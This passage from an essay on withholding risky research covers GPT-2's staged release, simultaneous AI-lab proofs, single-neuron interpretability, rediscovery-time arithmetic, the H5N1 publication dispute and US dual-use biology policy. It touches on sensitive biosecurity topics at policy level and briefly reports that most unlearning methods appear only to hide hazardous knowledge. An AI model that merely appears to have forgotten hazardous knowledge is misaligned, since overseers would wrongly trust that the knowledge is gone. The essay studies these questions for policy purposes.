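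A small start-up might fall below that line, but one of the few companies training the most capable models probably would not. That company's safety team could also use the finding, which would reduce the loss somewhat. Even so, withholding a finding looks least attractive when the laboratory most likely to rediscover it is a leading one that doesn't publish its training methods.

### GPT-2 in 2019

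OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is an early case of withholding that outsiders could follow as it happened. In February 2019 the company described a language model with 1.5 billion parameters but released only a version with 124 million, saying that people might use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers on the risks.

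Other people were copying the model throughout. In June Connor Leahy, then a student and later a co-founder of Conjecture, announced that he had built his own version and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and tests showed that his model was much weaker than the original. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month the two Brown University students released their version and estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI had planned its release in stages over almost nine months, but the public had a model of the same size after about six.

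Most of the groups that copied GPT-2 did not release a full-sized model before the students did, so someone could realistically rediscover a withheld finding and keep quiet about it. Leahy's decision also shows that a rediscoverer can sometimes be persuaded to wait, if somebody knows whom to talk to.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but this showed only that such misuse was possible. The delay may have helped, or few people may have wanted to misuse the model. It is hard to tell which, because smaller versions were public all along and there was no full release in February to compare against.

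Others would probably take longer to reproduce an unannounced finding than they took to reproduce GPT-2. OpenAI had published a paper on the model, so imitators knew that it worked and roughly how to build it. The announcement also prompted some of the copying, including the Brown students' version. Navaie's proposal to record every restriction in a public log would make secrecy accountable, but each entry would also hint that there was something worth finding.

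### Two laboratories, the same theorems

Recent cases in mathematics and computer science involve much shorter times. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes one such case. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999, held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In the last week of October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this is false, and Anthropic soon released its own.

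According to the provenance statement on Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Anthropic describes OpenAI's similar result as independent and concurrent. If Anthropic had decided that day to withhold the algorithm for a year, it would have stayed secret for only about ten days.

It happened again a month later, when the two companies released proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture about four hours apart, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, concerns polynomials that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) thought the techniques looked similar. Both proofs compress the problem and finish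 with diagonalization, one of the oldest methods in the field. Anthropic's bound is slightly stronger, and 张 notes that some key steps differ.

The releases came four hours apart, but there may have been a different gap between the discoveries. OpenAI may have already had a finished proof and posted it once Anthropic's appeared. In that case, both companies had independently reached the same result and kept it unpublished for a while.

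Simultaneous discovery is much older than AI, and two separate teams made the bird flu strains that set off the 2011 dispute. But famous conjectures are an extreme case, because everybody knows the question, several companies are working on it with similar models, and a computer can check the answer. An interpretability researcher often has to think of the question first, and may then spend months finding out whether the answer is right. Known cases can also make simultaneous discovery look more common than it is, because outsiders never hear about a result that one laboratory withholds and nobody else finds.

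### Two accounts of single neurons

Work on single neurons is a looser example from interpretability. In 2023, researchers on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread wrote that the neuron had turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Cammarata argued the opposite in October 2026, and Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a related conclusion on 23 November.

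They reached that result by different methods. Cammarata mostly studied what makes neurons fire and how they develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron adds to the model's output, and found that this contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

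If Cammarata had kept the essay private, a similar claim might have appeared within three to eight weeks, provided Shone and Dunlap would have done the same work without it. The essay had already gone viral when their posts came out, and its influence on them could have been anything from none to decisive. Still, several groups were doing related work in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues had found small circuits made of individual neurons, and Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

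This history fits badly with the assumption that rediscovery is equally likely every month. For about three years most of the field pursued other ideas, and then better tools and newer models made the same idea easy to reach. An author who stumbles on a finding early may have years before others rediscover it, but one who finds it because the conditions have just become right should expect others to find it soon.

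Published findings can also go unused. Cammarata traces the idea of neurons growing offshoots to a "forgotten subsection" of a 2021 paper that Cammarata helped write. Other people could have picked it up at any time in five years. Withholding a finding like that would have caused almost no delay, because developers weren't using the published version either.

Secrecy could have done more harm. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used single neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods do, and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. It also found that most of the methods it tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear only to hide it. Safety researchers who rely on those methods would want to know that quickly.

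### AI researchers and long embargoes

If *k* groups are searching independently and each would need *M* months on average, the first will succeed after *M*/*k* months on average. With three groups that would each need 18 months, the average rediscovery time is 6 months, and with nine it is 2 months. AI systems that do research act as extra groups, but copies of one model share its blind spots, so they shorten the time less than the same number of independent groups would.

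They are also cheap. Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens of output to find its 3-SAT algorithm. At an illustrative price of $50 per million tokens, that would cost $700, not counting any failed attempts. People don't need a laboratory's private model either. Aaronson describes a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, a basic network problem on which theorists had been stuck for decades. Its three human authors credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a public model, so anyone who pays for the model can ask it the same question.

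Interpretability researchers also use AI agents. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose some of their neurons, and Cammarata recommends using agents to test explanations in bulk. Within 18 days of Goodfire's technical paper, inneratom-ai had extended one of the paper's measurements from one model to 23. This was a follow-up to a published result, not a rediscovery, but it gives some idea of how fast such experiments now go.

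In October 2026 OpenAI found a much faster method of multiplying matrices, and by the end of November it had proved that no arithmetic circuit can do fundamentally better. Bill Gasarch joked in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that "a long time" without progress might now mean 23 or 35 days.

AI systems still fail at most hard problems. OpenAI's release of early October covered 372 open problems, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that these were under 10% of the problems OpenAI had tried. Rediscovery times may therefore vary widely, which would make an average misleading. Suppose half of all withheld findings have an *m* of 2 months and the other half an *m* of 60. A 12-month hold would then buy an average of 6.4 months, not the 10 months that the average *m* of 31 would suggest.

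Because some findings are rediscovered much sooner than others, an author can also learn from waiting. If nobody has published the finding after six months, the chance that it belongs to the slow half has risen from 50% to about 95%, and it may make sense to extend the hold. But this works only if those who rediscover the finding publish it. If they are companies that keep it private, the author will see no publication in those six months whether the finding is in the fast half or the slow half.

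For most findings, faster rediscovery weakens the case for a long embargo. Extending a hold from 12 months to 24 adds 5.7 months of expected delay when *m* is 24 months, 0.7 months when *m* is 6 months, and less than four hours when *m* is 2 months.

A shorter delay can still be worth as much as a longer one. Suppose AI makes everything three times as fast, so that *m* falls from 6 months to 2 while *h* and *b* both triple. A 4-month hold then gains 2.6 units, the same as the 12-month hold did before. This is true only if safety researchers speed up as much as everyone else and reviewing the finding costs no more than before. If rediscovery gets faster while safety work still waits for human judgment, withholding the finding gains fewer months, and each month is worth no more than it used to be.

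Reviewers would have to speed up as well. If *m* is 2 months, there is a 78% chance that somebody else will find the same result within three months, so a committee that met quarterly would often be discussing results that others had already found.

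## The H5N1 bird flu papers, 2011 to 2013

Biologists have already tried to review risky findings in a hurry. In the autumn of 2011, two teams were about to publish similar results on H5N1 bird flu, and the US government asked its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, whether they should. The board recommended redacting both papers. Fourteen weeks later it changed its advice, and the journals published both in full.

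### What the two teams found

H5N1 mostly infects birds. It seldom infects people and hardly ever spreads between them, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it died. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) points out that this figure covers only confirmed cases, so the true death rate is probably much lower.

Before 2011 nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve to spread easily among mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately showed that it could, each by making an altered virus that spread between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers often use ferrets because flu affects them in some of the same ways it affects people.

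The result was a warning that a similar virus might arise in nature. Health officials could use the details to look for dangerous changes in circulating viruses and perhaps prepare vaccines. But someone could also use them to make such a virus and release it deliberately, or a careless laboratory could make one and let it escape. Virologists disagreed about whether the altered viruses would be as contagious and harmful in people as in ferrets, so both the danger and the value of the warning were uncertain.

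The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Accounts differ on how the papers reached the NSABB. According to Enemark, the editors of *Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to NIH, which passed it to the board in October. Susan Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who was a member of the board, writes in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, which asked the board for advice.

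### The advice to redact

The board had little experience of such cases. In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, the board's chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, said the government had asked it to review only six papers since its creation in 2004. Two of them, in 2005, described the reconstruction of the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. The board supported publishing both and asked only that the authors explain the benefits for public health.

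This time the board's members spent hundreds of hours on the question, all in private. On 20 December 2011 the board advised that the authors publish their general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The members explained why in a January statement, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had unanimously judged that the harm from full publication would exceed the benefits, and they called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. They also compared the moment to the period before the Asilomar conference in the 1970s.

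Under the plan, everybody would learn that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but only people who needed the details for research or public health would receive them. The health department accepted the advice and said the government was working on a secure way to share the details. The editors of *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to redact the papers, on condition that the government build such a system. Bruce Alberts, then editor of *Science*, argued that many flu researchers needed the details, especially those already working with related strains.

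### Nobody to run the restricted list

About five years earlier, John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues had studied a similar scenario and concluded that the government would need a way to send sensitive results to a limited set of vetted users. Steinbruner said they told the NSABB, to no effect. Keim replied that working out the distribution was "not our job" and might fall to the health department. The journals were waiting for the government, and the board had no power to create the system it had recommended.

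Under a 1985 presidential directive, researchers may freely publish all fundamental research results unless the government classifies them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that this left American officials to choose between open publication and classification, unless they invoked export controls. Classification was impractical because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

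On 16 and 17 February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them flu researchers, to look for a practical solution. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and discussed what it would take to share the full details with only a restricted list of people. Some organisation would have to decide who qualified, send the details securely to people in many countries and keep them confidential. No such organisation existed, and the participants did not think anyone could create one quickly. Some also doubted that redaction would hide much, since the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details.

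Participants at the meeting concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers and that full disclosure was better for public health. They wanted a delay first, so that officials could explain the research to the public and review its safety. In *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, Butler quotes David Fidler, a specialist in international law, who pointed out that the deadlock remained because the US government still opposed full publication. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a persistent critic of the research, thought there was little left to protect because many flu researchers had already seen the papers.

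The Geneva meeting also showed how awkward it was for an American board to judge research that concerned so many countries. One of the two teams was Dutch and the other was partly Japanese. The countries where H5N1 was already circulating had representatives in Geneva, and their health officials most needed the findings. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO members had agreed that countries would share flu virus samples and receive a share of the benefits. If the United States withheld details, countries that supplied samples might feel cheated and stop cooperating. Keim had said that the board did not want the United States to dominate a global issue, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. But the board answered only to the US government, and other governments had no vote on it.

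### The second vote

Both teams revised their papers to clarify their results, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March at the government's request. Members read the new versions, questioned Fouchier and Kawaoka, and heard from flu researchers, health officials, journal editors and security experts. They also received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature.

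The board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper, but wanted several scientific clarifications in the manuscript first.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasoning on both sides. The board favoured unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create "a significant and near-term risk" to public health and safety, or the risks were too great for any benefit to justify. Both sides thought the papers still raised dual-use concerns, but they disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper met the board's standard for unrestricted communication.

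| Question | The majority of 12 | The minority of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Fouchier's paper immediately enabling? | No. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets | Yes. The viruses appeared to spread as claimed and to be about as dangerous as the original strain |
| Would the details help public health? | Probably, by improving surveillance and the choice of vaccine strains | Perhaps, but not soon. Natural viruses might evolve differently, and surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread |
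| What would withholding do to international cooperation? | It could damage cooperation that depends on the free exchange of information | They agreed that cooperation was essential, but doubted that the benefits would arrive in the near term |

The board considered a paper "immediately enabling" if somebody could use it in the near future to endanger public health or national security. This test was narrow: a paper could give a hostile laboratory a useful start on several years of work and still not count as immediately enabling. Even so, the board could not agree. Its eighteen members had read the same manuscript and questioned its author, but they disagreed largely on the factual question of whether Fouchier's virus combined two dangerous properties.

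The minority could accept Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains. The majority said that Fouchier should leave out any additional information that would let someone build a virus with both properties, and that such information would need a separate decision.

Both groups agreed that the United States urgently needed a way to give selected people access to sensitive results. The board expected more such results very soon.

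### Why the verdict changed

The official explanation is that the board judged different papers and had better information. Kawaoka thought he and his colleagues had given board members a clearer idea of what the work meant for public health. New data on natural viruses also made the findings look more useful for surveillance.

Other participants emphasised the practical difficulties. Ken Berns, a board member and geneticist at the University of Florida, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials had discovered "they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international way to get the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. Ebright also called the decision a practical one, and *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes his view that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak.

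In December the members had unanimously chosen redaction as a compromise, but by the second vote, in March, officials had in effect ruled it out. Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, reports that members had to choose between full publication and none. Some of the twelve may have decided that the papers were safe, and others that publishing them was better than suppressing them completely. We can't tell from the vote alone how many held each view.

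The new information still mattered, and the board could act on it because the journals had voluntarily held back both papers while the question was open. If the journals had printed them in December, a later finding that they were dangerous would have come too late. Yet much of what reassured the board came from the authors, who wanted to publish. Outsiders could not check the unpublished data or the security briefing.

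On 20 April the health secretary and Francis Collins, the director of NIH, accepted the board's advice. Collins said the information had clear value for public health and did not appear to enable direct misuse.

### Osterholm's letter

Board member Michael Osterholm, who directs the University of Minnesota's Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy, had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On 12 April he sent a six-page letter of criticism to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government. The letter leaked the next day. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) summarises it, though Osterholm's own centre publishes CIDRAP News.

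Osterholm argued that NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials cared more about escaping a dilemma than weighing the risks, though he did not accuse them of a sinister motive. The people who told the board how hard the experiments would be to copy worked in the same field as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the board's decision would affect their research. Nobody from frontline surveillance had spoken about whether the details would be useful there, and experts had told him that the details would change little without major new resources. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard. It had ignored, for example, the risk that irresponsible researchers would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories.

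Osterholm also thought the board had only postponed the problem. Fouchier had told the meeting about another result that was not in his manuscript, and Osterholm expected it to raise the same questions.

Patterson replied on 25 April, and CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) goes through her answers:

- The board's task was to judge the revised manuscripts and new evidence, and she thought Osterholm had mistaken this for a request to reconsider its earlier advice.
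- NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from him.
- An official from the US Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official had covered surveillance and control.
- Members of the board were themselves impartial experts, and after a long discussion most had judged that the data were not immediately enabling.
- Many members had found the security briefing "thorough and helpful", though she could not discuss its contents.

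Patterson added in the letter that there was "no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee", as quoted in CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012).

Patterson is more convincing about the agenda, since Osterholm had a chance to object before the meeting. Osterholm said he had recommended disinterested experts whom NIH did not invite, but Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him. Her reply is weakest on conflicts of interest, because even if every board member was impartial, the board relied on flu researchers for technical advice about how easily others could repeat the experiments.

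Ehrlich, who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said Osterholm had raised valid points. Two years later she identified a conflict of interest that did not depend on anyone's motives. An agency that funds research because it considers the work important also has a stake in seeing the results published. NIH had funded both teams and planned the meeting, and the head of the NIH institute that paid for the work was a non-voting member of the board. Ehrlich wanted the president to replace the board with an independent commission that could set its own agenda, and she wanted to limit the funding agency's role in discussions of its own projects.

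Ehrlich also described the problems secrecy had caused the board. Commentators who had not read the manuscripts guessed at their contents, some leaks misrepresented the discussions, and members bound to confidentiality could not correct them.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that anyone sending detailed information of this kind outside the European Union needed an export permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). The requirement came from European rules on goods and technology with both civil and military uses, which cover information as well as equipment and list highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses. No European government had applied the rules to a scientific manuscript before.

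Deliberately ignoring the licence requirement carried a penalty of up to six years in prison or a €78,000 fine. Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest. On 23 April officials in The Hague discussed the paper with scientists and security experts, and four days later the minister for foreign trade granted the licence. CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that the minister had considered the NSABB's advice and the American decision to follow it. The Dutch review was therefore not fully independent, and any fault in the American process could have influenced it.

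Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement itself in court. The rules exempt information already in the public domain and basic scientific research, and Fouchier's lawyer argued that both exemptions applied. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that the paper went beyond known methods, and took its publication in *Science* as a sign of novelty. It also ruled that developing an airborne H5N1 virus was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work counted as basic research.

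In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without deciding who was right, because it held that there was no case once Fouchier had received his licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, wrote in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that most people thought that scientists still had to ask for a licence, and that anyone who wanted to challenge the rule should go to court before asking. The Dutch government likewise told parliament that researchers must check before publishing whether they need a licence.

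The licence covered exports from the European Union, but scientists exchange findings in many other ways. Van der Bruggen said a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no permit, though readers around the world could see it within minutes. He thought requiring one for a conference talk or an email sounded ridiculous. Fouchier had announced his first results in Malta months before anybody mentioned a permit.

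Enemark criticised the rules for offering only a full permit or a refusal, when officials could not be confident that either was right. He proposed a permit for sending the complete findings to named recipients. This would let other researchers use and check the work, which a redacted paper would make difficult. He would also give the findings to every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, so that no country would suspect another of secret weapons research, but sharing them that widely would make them harder to keep secret.

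### The researchers' pause

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board's first recommendation, to redact the papers, never took effect, but the dispute still delayed them. They appeared between four and six months after that recommendation, although some of that time went into revising them.

On 20 January 2012, CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that 39 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had meanwhile promised in a letter to suspend some of their work for 60 days. The pause covered any work that made H5N1 more transmissible between mammals, and any experiments with the altered viruses. It applied to the research itself, whereas board members had discussed a pause in announcing results. NIH and other American agencies joined the pause.

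The pause lasted a year, until 40 scientists declared it over on 23 January 2013 in countries that had settled their safety rules (CIDRAP News, *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, 2013). The United States and Japan had not finished theirs. Fouchier said the group had not waited for the United States because nobody knew how long it would take. He said the work that NIH did not fund would restart within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait for American guidelines.

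Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. *Nature*, which had published one of the papers, admitted in an editorial that this assessment was missing, and said that formal risk calculations like those in the nuclear power industry would have improved the debate. Still, it credited the pause with closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits and better explanations of safety measures. Osterholm supported the research and trusted both teams to do it safely, but said a year of discussion had not settled how to share such details safely.

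The pause shows that scientists in a small field can stop work together without a law. Stopping was easier because few laboratories did these experiments and one funder, which also observed the pause, provided much of the money. But the same scientists decided when the pause had achieved enough.

### A review that came too late

Researchers had already obtained the results, discussed them at a conference and written them up before anyone asked whether they should be published. That left the NSABB with only bad options. Laura Kahn, a security expert at Princeton, said the time to act had been when the scientists applied for their grants. The board couldn't have stepped in at that stage on its own, because it could examine a project only when the health department asked it to.

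There had been earlier opportunities. Fouchier had sought NIH money for the work four or five years before the Malta conference, and his laboratory had raised its safety level to do it. Ehrlich noted that the experiments clearly fell within the categories of concern that American advisers had published in 2004 and 2007. Fouchier had also served on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Van der Bruggen said nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking any laboratory rule. Those rules were about containing the virus, and people had not realised how different controlling information would be.

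The Dutch government also acknowledged that Fouchier had learned of the permit requirement very late. After the dispute, the Dutch science academy recommended a permanent commission that researchers could consult throughout a project. The government declined in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that these offices were not independent because they were part of the government.

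Earlier review might have led the teams to change the experiments or agree in advance on how to share the results. The US government adopted early review in a policy it released on the first day of the board's March meeting. But van der Bruggen believed that Fouchier and his colleagues were surprised when their experiment worked. Reviewers who saw only the grant application might have been equally unsure, so he and others at the academy advised researchers to consider the risks before funding and keep reconsidering them as results came in.

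## The rules for reviewing dual-use biology, 2007 to 2026

In 2007, the NSABB suggested reviewing projects from their first proposal, before Dutch advisers recommended the same thing. It also suggested questions for anyone deciding how to communicate a risky result. Since then, the US government has changed its rules six times, moving from advising scientists on how to publish such results to deciding which experiments it will fund.

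### The questions a reviewer answers

NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* contains two lists of questions. Scientists use the first to judge how dangerous a project is. They consider what else someone would need in order to cause harm with the new information, whether those things are already available, how much skill it would take and whether any countermeasure exists. The second list is for deciding how to communicate a result that is already a concern, and a reviewer works through it in order:

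1. What information does the paper give, and how much of it is new?
2. Could somebody directly misuse it, or does it reveal a weakness in public health defences? How soon could the harm come? Might the public misunderstand the paper or panic?
3. If there is a risk, what good would publication do, and how soon? (If there is no risk, the reviewer stops before this question.)
4. Do the benefits outweigh the risks?
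5. What should the authors publish, when, and to whom?

The last question has several possible answers, which reviewers can combine. Authors might publish the paper as it is, add an explanation of its value and the safety measures, or remove technical details. They might publish at once or wait for "a clearly defined and agreed-upon endpoint". They might also share the result only with people who need it, or not publish it at all. The board conceded in a footnote that most journals cannot limit distribution. It thought limited distribution might make sense early in a project, when health experts need to start on countermeasures before the result is public. The bird flu manuscripts were long past that stage when the board saw them.

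The questions have no scores or weights, and nobody had to use them. The board admitted that any such judgment is subjective and wanted restrictions to be "the rare exception rather than the rule".

The board also listed seven kinds of result that deserve a closer look, and they have shaped American rules ever since. They are results that could help someone:

- make a biological agent or toxin more harmful;
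- defeat immunity or a vaccine;
- make an agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- make it more stable or easier to spread;
- change which species or tissues it infects;
- make a whole population more susceptible to it;
- create a new pathogen, or bring back an eradicated or extinct one.

Results of these kinds were not automatically a concern. The board thought instructions for making seasonal flu as deadly as the 1918 strain would probably raise concern, but a routine search for the genes that make a microbe virulent probably would not.

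### Attaching conditions to grants

The government adopted its first mandatory review policy in March 2012, during the dispute over the H5N1 papers. Aftergood (2012) explained in *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* that it covered 15 agents and toxins that officials thought carried the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. A project needed review if it used one of them and could produce one of the seven results. The policy narrowed the last result to bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent. The funding agency reviewed the project and could require a plan to reduce the risk, which could cover how the scientists communicated their results. Officials could also ask for voluntary redaction. If milder measures were not enough, the government could classify the research or stop funding it.

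The government next released draft rules for universities, in February 2013. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* connected the draft and one other document to the bird flu controversy. The government issued the final version on 24 September 2014, after 38 comments from institutions and researchers, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*. The same 15 agents triggered review, but scientists now had to notify their employers about worrying projects. The employer had to evaluate the project and tell the government if it shared the concern, or risk losing federal money.

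Andrew Hebbeler, a White House science official quoted in Medical Xpress (2014), said the reason for this was that scientists know their own work best and new concerns may arise after the government has reviewed a proposal. The rules therefore dealt with part of the H5N1 problem, in which a result was more striking than the grant application had suggested. They also gave universities more work, as Rebecca Moritz warned in the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*.

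### The funding pause and P3CO

Three weeks later, in October 2014, the government paused new funding for experiments that scientists expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier to spread between mammals through the air. The government also asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily while advisers assessed the risks.

In 2007 the board was concerned with the misuse of information, "not the conduct of the research itself", but by 2014 many critics were more afraid that an altered virus would escape from a laboratory. In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024) described biosafety as protecting people from pathogens and biosecurity as protecting pathogens from people who might use them for harm. Redacting a paper does not prevent an accident in the authors' laboratory, so people worried about accidents had to intervene before the experiment.

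Funding was an effective way to regulate gain-of-function research. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale estimated in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do gain-of-function research of concern. A handful are in the United States, where NIH has historically funded the work.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework called P3CO, short for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight. The framework applied to any pathogen rather than a fixed list, and required review if scientists expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced version that was likely to be both highly virulent and able to spread uncontrollably among people. The funding agency referred such proposals to a panel in the health department, which could recommend funding, changing or rejecting them.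 Reviewers also considered whether the scientists would communicate their results responsibly, although no results existed yet.

### The 2024 policy and Executive Order 14292

In May 2024, the White House combined the separate rules for dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens into one policy. The first category covered research of concern on agents from the federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, which is much longer than the old list of 15. The second covered work that could create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Institutions and funding agencies would review both categories, and the funding department would also review the second.

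Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need review under the new rules, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, experts thought the existing restrictions were too weak and the new policy would provide strong oversight. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the government would not give the public details of the risky projects. Other critics objected that no independent agency would review proposals (Zimmer and Anthes, 2025).

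Universities spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and told it to arrange for agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered. The report adds that on 7 May NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research.

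The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement policy. Reason (2025) reported that critics of gain-of-function research, who had welcomed the order, now feared that the administration would not impose meaningful restrictions. The new policy came more than ten months after the deadline.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces all the earlier policies on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens. It has no list of agents, and applies to any experiment with a biological agent if the work could produce one of seven outcomes and lead to "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs hospitals. The seven outcomes are nearly the same as those on the board's 2007 list, but the scientist's justification now counts for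 less. In 2007 the board excluded work that disrupted immunity for a good clinical or agricultural reason, whereas the 2026 policy mentions medical benefits only in a footnote, as something to weigh against the harm.

How likely the outcome is determines whether an agency may pay for the work:

- If an experiment seeks or achieves one of the outcomes, or has "a substantial risk" of achieving it, it is dangerous gain-of-function research and no federal agency may fund it.
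- If it "could potentially" produce one, an agency may fund it after an outside review has confirmed that it does not belong in the first group.

Elsewhere, officials explain that an outcome has potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. Nobody has put a number on either phrase. A scientist whose experiment has, say, a 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible can't tell from the text whether the government would review it or refuse to fund it.

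The policy also forbids federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, and for work that institutions or individuals of concern do outside the United States.

### From attestation to decision

A proposal passes through several hands:

1. The lead scientist, called the principal investigator, states in writing whether the work meets either definition. If it may, the scientist analyses its risks and benefits together with an institutional review entity. This has at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest.
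2. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, the scientist and the institution write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must include any changes needed to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
3. A single independent third-party review body, which serves the whole government, sends the agency a recommendation. It should do so within 90 days if practicable, or within 30 in some emergencies and national security cases.
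4. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institution checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

The review body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations, the statements that a project is not covered, each year. Scientists who find that their work may have become covered must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report it, they and their institutions can lose their grants and be ineligible for new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

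The new body is closer to the independent commission that Susan Ehrlich wanted after the H5N1 dispute, but the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it and the agencies still make the final decision. It must at least publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations.

### Publication and computer models

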